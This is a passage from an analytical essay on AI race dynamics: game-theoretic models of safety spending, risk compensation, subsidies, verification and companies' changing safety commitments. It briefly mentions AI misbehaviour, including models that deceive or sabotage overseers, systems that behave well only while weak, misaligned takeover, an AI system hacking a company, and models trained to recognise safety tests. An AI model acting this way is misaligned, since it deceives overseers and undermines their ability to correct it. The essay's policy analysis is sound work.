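Here $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and $P$ is the performance of its system. $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the amounts of computing power it spends on safety and performance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive that spending is at the start, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well the returns hold up as spending grows. The number $\theta$ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable, so a high $\theta$ means a large alignment tax. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

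Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a subsidy leads every developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if $\theta$ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent if $\theta$ is 1.5, even though developers spend twice as much on safety. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes a safe outcome more likely only when $\theta$ is less than $\alpha/\beta$. Above that level, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely, because developers cut performance by more than they cut safety.

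If a subsidy for one developer is large enough, rivals become practically unable to compete, and the favoured developer can be careful. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches 100 percent. A moderate subsidy may make a safe outcome less likely by intensifying the race. The result for large subsidies holds only if developers care just about winning, so it fails if they value getting powerful AI sooner for its own sake.

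In the model, a government subsidy for the most cautious developer reliably improves safety only if the developers differ greatly in how hard they think safety is, and only if the danger comes solely from whoever wins. Subsidising a developer that is slightly more cautious than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival responds by putting less effort into safety. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to be more damaging, it can even be better to subsidise the less cautious developer. That relieves the pressure on the developer most tempted to take risks, and its cautious rival gives up less safety to keep pace.

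Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they don't present them as proven. Nobody knows $\theta$ for the systems that could cause a catastrophe. Without an estimate, a government can't be sure whether a general subsidy for AI computing would raise or lower the risk.

### The case that the incentives are fixed

Fines, inspections and subsidies all require someone with the power to impose them. What if developers had to rely on voluntary restraint? Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions under which such restraint is likely to fail:

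1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each chooses between holding back and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.
4. All of them would be better off if everyone held back.
5. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

The third and fourth conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, they guarantee that everyone presses ahead and ends up worse off. Dasdan has checked the proof by computer, so the dispute is about whether AI development meets the conditions.

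The case for the third condition is that an actor that presses ahead gains an enormous lead if its rivals hold back, and avoids being left behind if they don't. Dasdan calls this plausible but not established, and cites a model in which the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some parameter values. For others, each side would hold back if it expected the rest to do the same. Dasdan also rates AI as harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on most of eight dimensions, but those ratings are one person's judgement.

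Even in a prisoner's dilemma, actors who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep to an agreement because they fear that breaking it will start the race again. Let $G$ be what an actor gains by cheating for one period while the others comply, and let $v$ be how much better off it is each period when everyone holds back than when everyone races. Let $\psi$ be the chance that the others detect the cheating. Finally, let $\delta$ be the weight the actor gives to the next period compared with this one. If the only punishment is a permanent return to racing, Dasdan shows that the agreement holds when every actor satisfies

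$$\frac{G}{v}\le\psi\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

If others have a 20 percent chance of detecting a breach, an actor with $\delta=0.9$ will comply as long as cheating gains it no more than 1.8 times $v$. With an 80 percent chance of detection, the limit rises to 7.2 times $v$. So technical work on verification, which raises the chance of detection $\psi$, could make an agreement hold without changing anyone's reward for cheating.

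An actor that expects the winner to dominate the world is much harder to restrain. Its $G$ is enormous, and it gives little weight to later rounds because it doesn't expect its rivals to be able to punish it. This is the strongest reason to think the incentives are fixed, but it depends heavily on what the actor believes it would gain by winning.

### The case that racing is a mistake

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against that belief. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, then revise them in three steps. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The table gives an actor's payoff in each situation.

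| Considerations included | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Also the added dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers added by a race include takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of a well-aligned one, and a preventive war started by the losing side. Alignment research alone would address only the risk of takeover. A race would also make that research less effective. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

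Winning the race might not let a developer or state dominate its rivals. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be difficult to keep because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

In the final row, each side does best by holding back if the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. With these payoffs, an actor should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. With the advocates' payoffs, it should not hold back, however likely its rival is to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-third figure is just an illustration.

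The argument depends on the last revision more than it seems to. After the first two revisions, racing alone is worth the same as holding back together, and racing is still better if the other side races. A cautious government would therefore still race. Its choice changes only when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, an increase that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by the benefits of cooperation and, to a lesser extent, deterrence. They look to verification and enforcement to make cooperation more likely in practice. A government that accepted all their warnings but saw no way to check on its rival could reasonably keep racing.

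They also argue that the belief that a rival will race regardless can be self-fulfilling, because one country's racing convinces others that they must race too. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That argument weakens as governments invest more.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with simpler games. In an ordinary arms race, each side has ten units of wealth, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either or both sides build, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed. If the other side holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing.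 If the other side builds, building loses six on average and holding back loses ten. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

The result depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 5 to 10 percent, so the arms race would continue. In these payoffs, though, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8 percent. Two governments that agree about the probability could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad extinction would be.

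Grace also gives an example in which slowing down is the better choice even when the rival races at full speed. Unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a developer that moves from no safety work to full safety work gives up its 50 percent chance of winning. Half the benefit of its safety work spreads to the rival, though. The developer does best by working only on safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning. Grace considers the model crude and claims only that the right choice of speed is far from obvious. The example also requires the rival to use another developer's safety research.

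### Correcting beliefs and changing payoffs

If racing is a mistake, it should be easier to stop. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, although no treaty forbids it, because almost nobody would gain by doing so. Once people know that they would not gain by racing, nobody has to enforce an agreement to stop. Askell and colleagues likewise note that correcting mistaken beliefs about the payoffs can end a race that those beliefs caused.

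Ending a race caused by payoffs takes much more than correcting beliefs. Someone has to make cutting corners unprofitable for every serious competitor, detect breaches, and keep doing both as AI becomes more valuable and cheating more tempting. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is only sometimes true. Charities and universities can correct beliefs themselves, but they need governments to change payoffs.

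Beliefs can still be hard to change. People whose income or status depends on building AI have a motive to believe that it is safe, or that somebody worse will build it if they stop. Almost everyone also has to be persuaded. If five developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of being convinced, the chance of convincing all five would be only 33 percent. Accurate information might even strengthen the case for racing, if it showed that catastrophe was less likely than people feared or that a small lead really was decisive.

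Knowing about a danger doesn't change who suffers the harm. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, and emissions remain high partly because each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns but suffers only a share of the damage. AI may be different, since an AI takeover would also destroy the company or government that caused it. AI would be more like climate change if the harm came slowly or fell mostly on other people.

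Some developers may understand the danger, prefer that everyone slow down, and race only because they expect others to. More warnings about AI risk would do little to change their minds. Inspections and other forms of verification are more useful than persuasion here because they give these developers evidence of what their rivals are doing.

Companies' responses to pressure give some evidence of which of these causes is behind a race, though its speed does not. If a company slows down after a worrying test result, although its rivals and the law haven't changed, its earlier beliefs were probably part of the cause. If it slows down only when it can see that its rivals have too, distrust is the more likely explanation. If it keeps cutting corners until the fines exceed the profits, it is responding to payoffs, and a government will have to step in to change its behaviour.

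## Does technical research make AI safer while developers compete?

Technical researchers can make a safe AI system cheaper to build, but developers decide what to do with the saving. They might accept the extra safety, or they might build a more powerful system that is as dangerous as the old one, particularly if they expect their rivals to do so. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which researchers learn to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and teach every relevant company and government how to do it. Several years later in the scenario, the systems in use are just as risky as before.

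### How developers spend a safety breakthrough

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study cases like this. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to put the model online, explains it with a curve that shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. The curve resembles the frontier in Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model, but in this model, competition determines where on the curve each company ends up.

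A breakthrough moves the curve up, so a company that keeps its performance the same gets a safer system. But extra performance now requires giving up less safety than before. Each company can gain on its rivals by increasing performance, and each expects the others to do the same. They move along the new curve towards higher performance until the added risk would outweigh the gain. By then, the extra danger may cancel the breakthrough's whole safety benefit.

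This is called risk compensation, and it also happens outside AI. People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, though usually not enough to cancel out all the protection. Modeling Cooperation expects the effect to be stronger in AI because companies are competing, outsiders suffer much of the harm, and regulation is weak or absent.

The following example, with invented formulas, shows how the benefit can disappear completely. Two developers each choose a performance level $p$ between 0 and 1. A system with performance $p$ avoids disaster with probability $1-cp$, where $c$ is the safety lost per unit of performance. Each developer's chance of winning the market is its share of the total performance. It earns 1 if it wins without causing a disaster, and 0 otherwise. The first developer therefore maximises

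$$(1-cp_1)\,\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Say both have chosen the same $p$. If one raises its performance by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/4p$, and each extra win is worth $1-cp$. The half of races it would have won anyway become riskier, which costs it $c\varepsilon/2$. It stops when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{1-cp}{4p}=\frac{c}{2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad cp=\frac{1}{3}$$

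Each system is then safe with probability two-thirds, whatever the value of $c$. If researchers halve $c$, both developers double their performance and the danger stays the same.

Developers stop compensating when more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation calls this point the performance boundary, and in the example it is $p=1$. Once developers reach it, any further fall in $c$ makes their systems safer. Developers who worry little about safety may already be there. The table compares two careful developers, who judge the danger correctly, with two careless ones, who think it is a fifth of its true size.

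| Safety lost per unit of performance, $c$ | Careful pair: performance | Careful pair: chance of safety | Careless pair: performance | Careless pair: chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 67% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 67% | 1 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 67% | 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 80% |

Reducing $c$ from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the careless pair 10 percentage points safer but doesn't make the careful pair any safer. Modeling Cooperation uses the full model and also reaches the counterintuitive conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies don't care about safety, because those companies have no more performance to gain by cutting safety. Among companies that are somewhat careful, only the largest improvements are sure to help. This pattern resembles Jensen and colleagues' result about subsidising the less cautious developer.

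This assumes that the careless developers use the new technique, which they may not bother to do if it slows them down. It also assumes that the boundary stays where it is. If safety research helps developers push the boundary outwards, some risk compensation returns, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of it than among companies far from the boundary.

### Can a safety advance raise the total risk?

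In some versions of the safety-performance model, a safety advance makes the world more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation considers this result highly unlikely to apply in practice and says it requires two restrictive assumptions. The advance must work at every level of performance, and the model must use one particular formula to determine the winner.

A safety advance could also raise risk by leading a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. At 15 percent, it waits. Researchers then cut the risk to 9 percent, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 9 percent risk instead of none. A company might well accept a risk that the public would not, since it collects the profits and bears only part of the harm. But if the company or a rival would have released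 the system at 15 percent anyway, the research helped.

Gan's model of three racing companies suggests a smaller loss from risk compensation. The companies start by putting half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept that share the same, the chance would fall to 63 percent. In the model, they raise the share to 61 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. For productivity improvements up to a doubling, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. At a doubling, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 44 percent, compared with 32 percent if they had kept the share at half.

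Governance work can lose some of its benefit in the same way. In Gan's earlier scenario, where every company must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the companies also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the research share had stayed at 50 percent, so competition again cancels about a quarter of the gain. Risk compensation is therefore a poor argument for governance in general. It better supports rules that limit how fast companies develop AI than rules that only make them devote more resources to safety.

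None of these percentages comes from observing real companies. The whole gain disappears in the invented example and about 30 percent of it disappears in Gan's model, mostly because the two use different formulas for danger and for winning.

### When safety research makes restraint easier

The choice of model can even reverse the effect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at speed $g$, measured as a fraction of a company's top speed. There is no danger as long as that knowledge can handle the most capable system. Companies can race at top speed or "pace", which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety knowledge.

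Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the danger is a constant $\lambda$ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. The companies can keep pacing for good only if

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

and racing regardless of what happens stops being an equilibrium when

$$\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$$

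With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.45$, if safety advances at half of top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. If it advances at 80 percent of top speed, the limits drop to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes an equilibrium and racing stops being one. Faster safety research changes the outcome because a company that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth.

Safety research doesn't always determine whether companies race. When the danger lies between the two limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and companies that expect a race will race. If the danger grows gradually from zero as capabilities move ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to top speed. The model also assumes that both companies know exactly how much capability is safe, which real companies don't.

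In the safety-performance model, a company has no way to reward a rival for holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back because each can see what the other is doing and will race if the other races. Safety research may therefore be worth more when someone has also made it possible for companies to see whether their rivals are holding back.

### Work that companies would have paid for anyway

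Another argument, which has gained force in 2026, concerns who pays for safety research. Companies have commercial reasons to fund some of it, because a model that behaves badly can damage their brand, bring lawsuits or prompt regulation. A profit-maximizing company will fund safety work until an extra dollar would earn just as much in capability research.

Let $s$ be what the company spends on safety, $e$ what outsiders spend on the same kind of work, $V(s+e)$ the commercial value of all that work to the company, and $m$ the return on a dollar of capability research. The company chooses $s$ so that

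$$V'(s+e)=m$$

This condition fixes the total, $s+e$, so every outside dollar replaces one of the company's. If the company wants $100 million of work and a foundation supplies $20 million, the company spends $80 million and can put the $20 million it saves into capabilities, in which case the foundation has in effect paid for faster AI.

In the extreme case, companies completely offset outside safety research by cutting their own. But they may not notice the outside work or trust it enough to make cuts, and one published method can help several companies, including some that were spending too little. People who care about preventing catastrophe may also do the work better than a company would have. There is no offset for research that a company wasn't funding, because it has nothing to cut.

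The argument favors more ambitious research because a theory that matters only for much more capable systems won't help sell today's products, and no single company could keep its benefits to itself. Advocacy can also increase safety work by changing companies' incentives. If a liability law raises the amount of safety work a company finds worthwhile from $100 million to $150 million, the company pays the extra $50 million.

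But companies can also respond to advocates by lobbying harder. Defenders of the argument reply that the extra lobbying at least costs companies money, and that each additional dollar probably achieves less. Both points are plausible, but companies have far more to spend, so an advocacy group can't assume that their lobbying won't offset its work.

A bolder version of the argument compares society to a thermostat. Visible AI failures frighten companies, voters and governments, who demand more safety work. That work prevents further visible failures, so the demand falls. Research that makes today's systems behave better could then reduce the pressure for safety without doing much about hidden dangers, such as a system that behaves well only while it is weak. Some people who accept this argument would delay installing certain safeguards until AI systems are nearly capable of taking over, so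 that smaller failures can serve as warnings.

Delaying safeguards seems unwise. Even supporters of the idea are unsure when the right moment to install them would be. People would suffer from the failures in the meantime, and a frightened government might respond with a bad law or a faster national programme. Funders can still follow the more modest advice to ask whether a company would soon have done the same research itself.

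The two kinds of offset can also combine. If companies cut their own spending by half of what outsiders contribute, and a faster race cancels 30 percent of the remaining benefit, a project achieves about 35 percent of what its funder expected. These figures are illustrative, but offsets of this size would change many rankings. In the earlier example, $100 million of research would reduce the alignment tax by 0.7 points instead of 2.

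### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

The earlier objection that new safeguards slow only the careful companies comes from *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, and it rests on four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
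4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more outside safeguards than reckless ones do.

The essay then compares three situations. In the first, which it treats as the present one, research is strong but policy is weak, and reckless companies pull ahead, attract investment and use their better AI to build even better AI. In the second, both are weak, and cautious companies are only slightly slower and could still take the lead through a lucky breakthrough. In the third, both are strong, and every company has to use the safeguards, with fines driving out those that evade them. The essay ranks the second situation above the first, so more research would make things worse unless policy caught up.

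Whether a new safeguard reduces the overall risk depends on how much it lowers the cautious company's chance of leading. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to lead, with a 20 percent chance of disaster if the cautious one leads and 40 percent if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 30 percent. A new safeguard then halves the cautious company's risk to 10 percent but slows it down. The overall risk rises only if the cautious company's chance of leading falls from one-half to below one-third. If the reckless company adopts the part of the safeguard that slows it least and reduces its own risk to 34 percent, the cautious company's chance would have to fall below one-sixth. These figures are invented, but a safeguard that halves a developer's risk has to slow that developer a great deal before the research increases the overall risk.

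The essay calls the second premise perhaps its weakest. Safety tests use computing power, a failed test can mean retraining, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. The essay cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it says stopped federal contractors from using the company's products. But a reckless company might suffer a failure that sets it back further than testing would have, and investors or business customers might prefer a safer company. The essay says investors probably don't care much, because otherwise they would be paying for more safety research and asking for stronger rules.

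It also assumes that cautious companies remain cautious as they lose ground. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to what their opponents had just done. If companies behave like those players, an expensive safeguard could also fail because the cautious company drops it to catch up. However, the participants were playing a game and had no safety staff, customers or regulators to answer to.

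When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down rather than speed up. In the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, as described by UChicago Harris (2026), competitors should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A company that only adds safeguards might not convince its rivals that it will stay slow.

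### Do customers reward alignment?

All these arguments rest on the assumption that safety reduces a developer's sales or slows it down. Rinehart argues instead that competition rewards alignment, and bases this partly on new ways of measuring it. One tool, the Petri auditor agent, puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A second model scores the results, so a team can treat alignment like any other engineering target. Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, has described this score as the first alignment metric that researchers can steadily improve on.

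Rinehart points to a fall in misalignment scores during 2025, with xAI as an exception among the large developers, but accepts that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability. The scores don't show that competition caused the fall, since employees' concern about safety could have had the same effect.

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, explains why customers might supply the incentive. A large business choosing between two equally capable models will probably take the one it believes is safer, since an accident would be expensive. Frazier suggests that company leaders may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. For the incentive to work, customers must understand the risks and have a wide choice of models. Understanding the risks is becoming easier as researchers publish tests and a California law,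 SB 53, makes developers disclose some safety information. Frazier thinks choice is still far too limited in the consumer market, where OpenAI had about 60 percent of sales.

Frazier proposes more competition, with public data and computing power to help new companies enter, but concedes that having many companies at the frontier may raise the risk of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control or theft of a model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Each company would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win.

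Both views can be right, because customers reward only the safety they notice. A system that deletes files will lose sales, but customers won't know to avoid one that behaves well until it can do serious damage. They also have no say over what a company does with a model before selling it. Frazier's argument is strongest when two models are equally capable, because a customer may overlook a small difference in safety if the riskier model does the job much better.

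Competition can make companies release AI too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that they release it too early when being first brings an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety.

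Outside funders can therefore add more by funding research on dangers that customers can't see, but companies may have no commercial reason to use the results. Whether they do depends heavily on how easy and cheap the research is to adopt, and on any pressure to adopt it.

### Technical work that changes incentives

Some technical research can supply that pressure. Researchers can demonstrate a danger, build tests that regulators use to decide what a company may release, or develop ways to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. Each could raise a developer's safety budget, even if it doesn't directly make any AI system safer.

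A demonstration works by changing beliefs. Researchers might show in a laboratory that a model will sabotage its overseers under certain conditions. If the developer's managers then think a disaster is more likely, and they would suffer from it too, they have a selfish reason to slow down somewhat. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with safety advancing at 80 percent of top speed, companies race if the danger is 0.15 and pace if it is 0.45. Raising both companies' estimate of the danger from 0.15 to 0.45 could therefore end the race.

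Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out that a developer that shares the researchers' values but doubts the risk will be grateful for good evidence of it. But he also expects the evidence to be confusing enough for developers to discredit some of it. A company can say that the laboratory conditions were artificial, or fix only the behaviour that researchers demonstrated without addressing its cause.

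There is little evidence that demonstrations have raised budgets. Some people credit the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company, with making safety and security much more commercially valuable to developers. If they are right, the change came from a real accident, which is harder to dismiss than an experiment. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Their statements suggest that leaders of the main American companies take the danger seriously, but don't show what persuaded them, and expressing support commits a company to little.

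Tests affect budgets more directly if failing one has consequences. For example, a rule might impose a three-month delay on any model that fails a safety test, costing the company $600 million. If the company thinks its model has a 50 percent chance of failing, and some safety work would cut that to 20 percent, the rule should make it willing to pay up to $180 million for the work. Without the rule, it would pay only what the work was worth to customers and to its reputation.

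Whether the company spends that money on making the model safer depends on how good the test is. If it could get the same reduction by spending $20 million on teaching the model to recognise the test, it would be tempted to do that. Researchers who make the test harder to game therefore increase the real safety the rule produces, which legislators can't do themselves.

Companies have accepted more outside testing, but mostly without consequences for bad results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for each of them to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. As Gan notes, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, such audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. The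 signatories say it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. If a law attached delays or fines to a bad audit, the same tests would influence companies' budgets much more.

Verification helps a developer or government that would slow down if it could be sure others were too. Fudenberg and Koh examine the case where companies can hide their newest models for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, pacing holds only if the delay is below some limit. With the earlier values of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, and a discount rate of 3, raising the danger from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this limit about seven times as long. Demonstrations and verification can therefore partly substitute for each other, because companies that fear a disaster more can keep an agreement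 with slower inspections.

In this model, verification matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where companies want mutual restraint but would profit from cheating if they could hide it for long enough. If the danger is lower, both companies prefer to race, and no amount of transparency makes pacing hold. Pacing holds at higher levels of danger however long cheating stays hidden.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out what verification would involve in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Under their agreement, a coalition led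 by the United States and China could hold back superintelligence for decades if necessary.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. To enforce these rules, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory, and check what owners used them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

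Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want researchers to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. These would let owners use more chips for harmless purposes with fewer inspections. The agreement would then be less burdensome, so governments should be more willing to join it.

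Such tools have not yet produced an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist. But there is some demand for the tools. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace frontier AI. Scher and colleagues want verification methods ready before governments decide they need them, because monitoring may get harder over time.

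## How far have companies and governments changed course under pressure?

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made many safety commitments, kept some and dropped others. That record is the most direct evidence of how far their incentives can be changed, but it is easy to misread. A change of course is stronger evidence the more the actor gave up to make it, the more clearly outside pressure caused it, and the longer it lasted.

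An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence that outsiders can move a company, because any company can make a promise that requires none. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a certain company is movable, and the company then signs a statement in favour of safety. If 90 percent of movable companies would sign, and so would 80 percent of immovable ones, the funder should raise that estimate from 50 to only 53 percent. If the company instead holds back a profitable product for six months, which 30 percent of movable companies and 5 percent of immovable ones would do, the estimate should rise to 86 percent. These figures are invented, but most of the news from 2026 is more like the signed statement than the delayed product.

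If a company would have acted anyway, its decision does not show what campaigning can achieve. A safeguard that a company keeps only until a rival catches up may be missing when people need it most.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar document. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. The company presented the policy as a promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until it could keep the risk acceptable, so many readers expected it to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

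Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

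Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) bases its argument mainly on competition. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

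Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace or greatly speed up whole teams of top researchers. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. In such a race, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

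If Anthropic means what it writes, pressing it to slow down unilaterally will achieve little, while inspections or laws that cover its rivals could achieve a lot. But a company that only wanted to keep racing could give the same explanation.

Anthropic dropped its old promise before reaching the levels at which it might have had to pause, so nobody found out whether it would have. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that from the second version onwards, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant a very expensive set of safeguards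 or a halt.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. The escape clause partly defends Anthropic against the charge of breaking its word, but it doesn't reassure anyone who had counted the 2023 promise as a large increase in the company's safety budget.

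The measures that did cost something have lasted better. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it is still committed to maintaining them whatever its rivals do. Anthropic says the expense was reasonable. It kept the measures it could afford alone and gave up the others, as one would expect from a company with a real but limited safety budget.

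OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have one. California, New York and the European Union later required developers of the most capable models to publish such frameworks. The voluntary promise thus helped to produce a legal duty to publish a plan, but the commitment to stop did not become law.

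Public criticism hasn't led Anthropic to restore the promise. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, as reported in the newsletter *AISN #86*.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic gave up something more tangible in April 2026, when it decided not to offer its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could be used for hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations and more than 40 others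 that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations.

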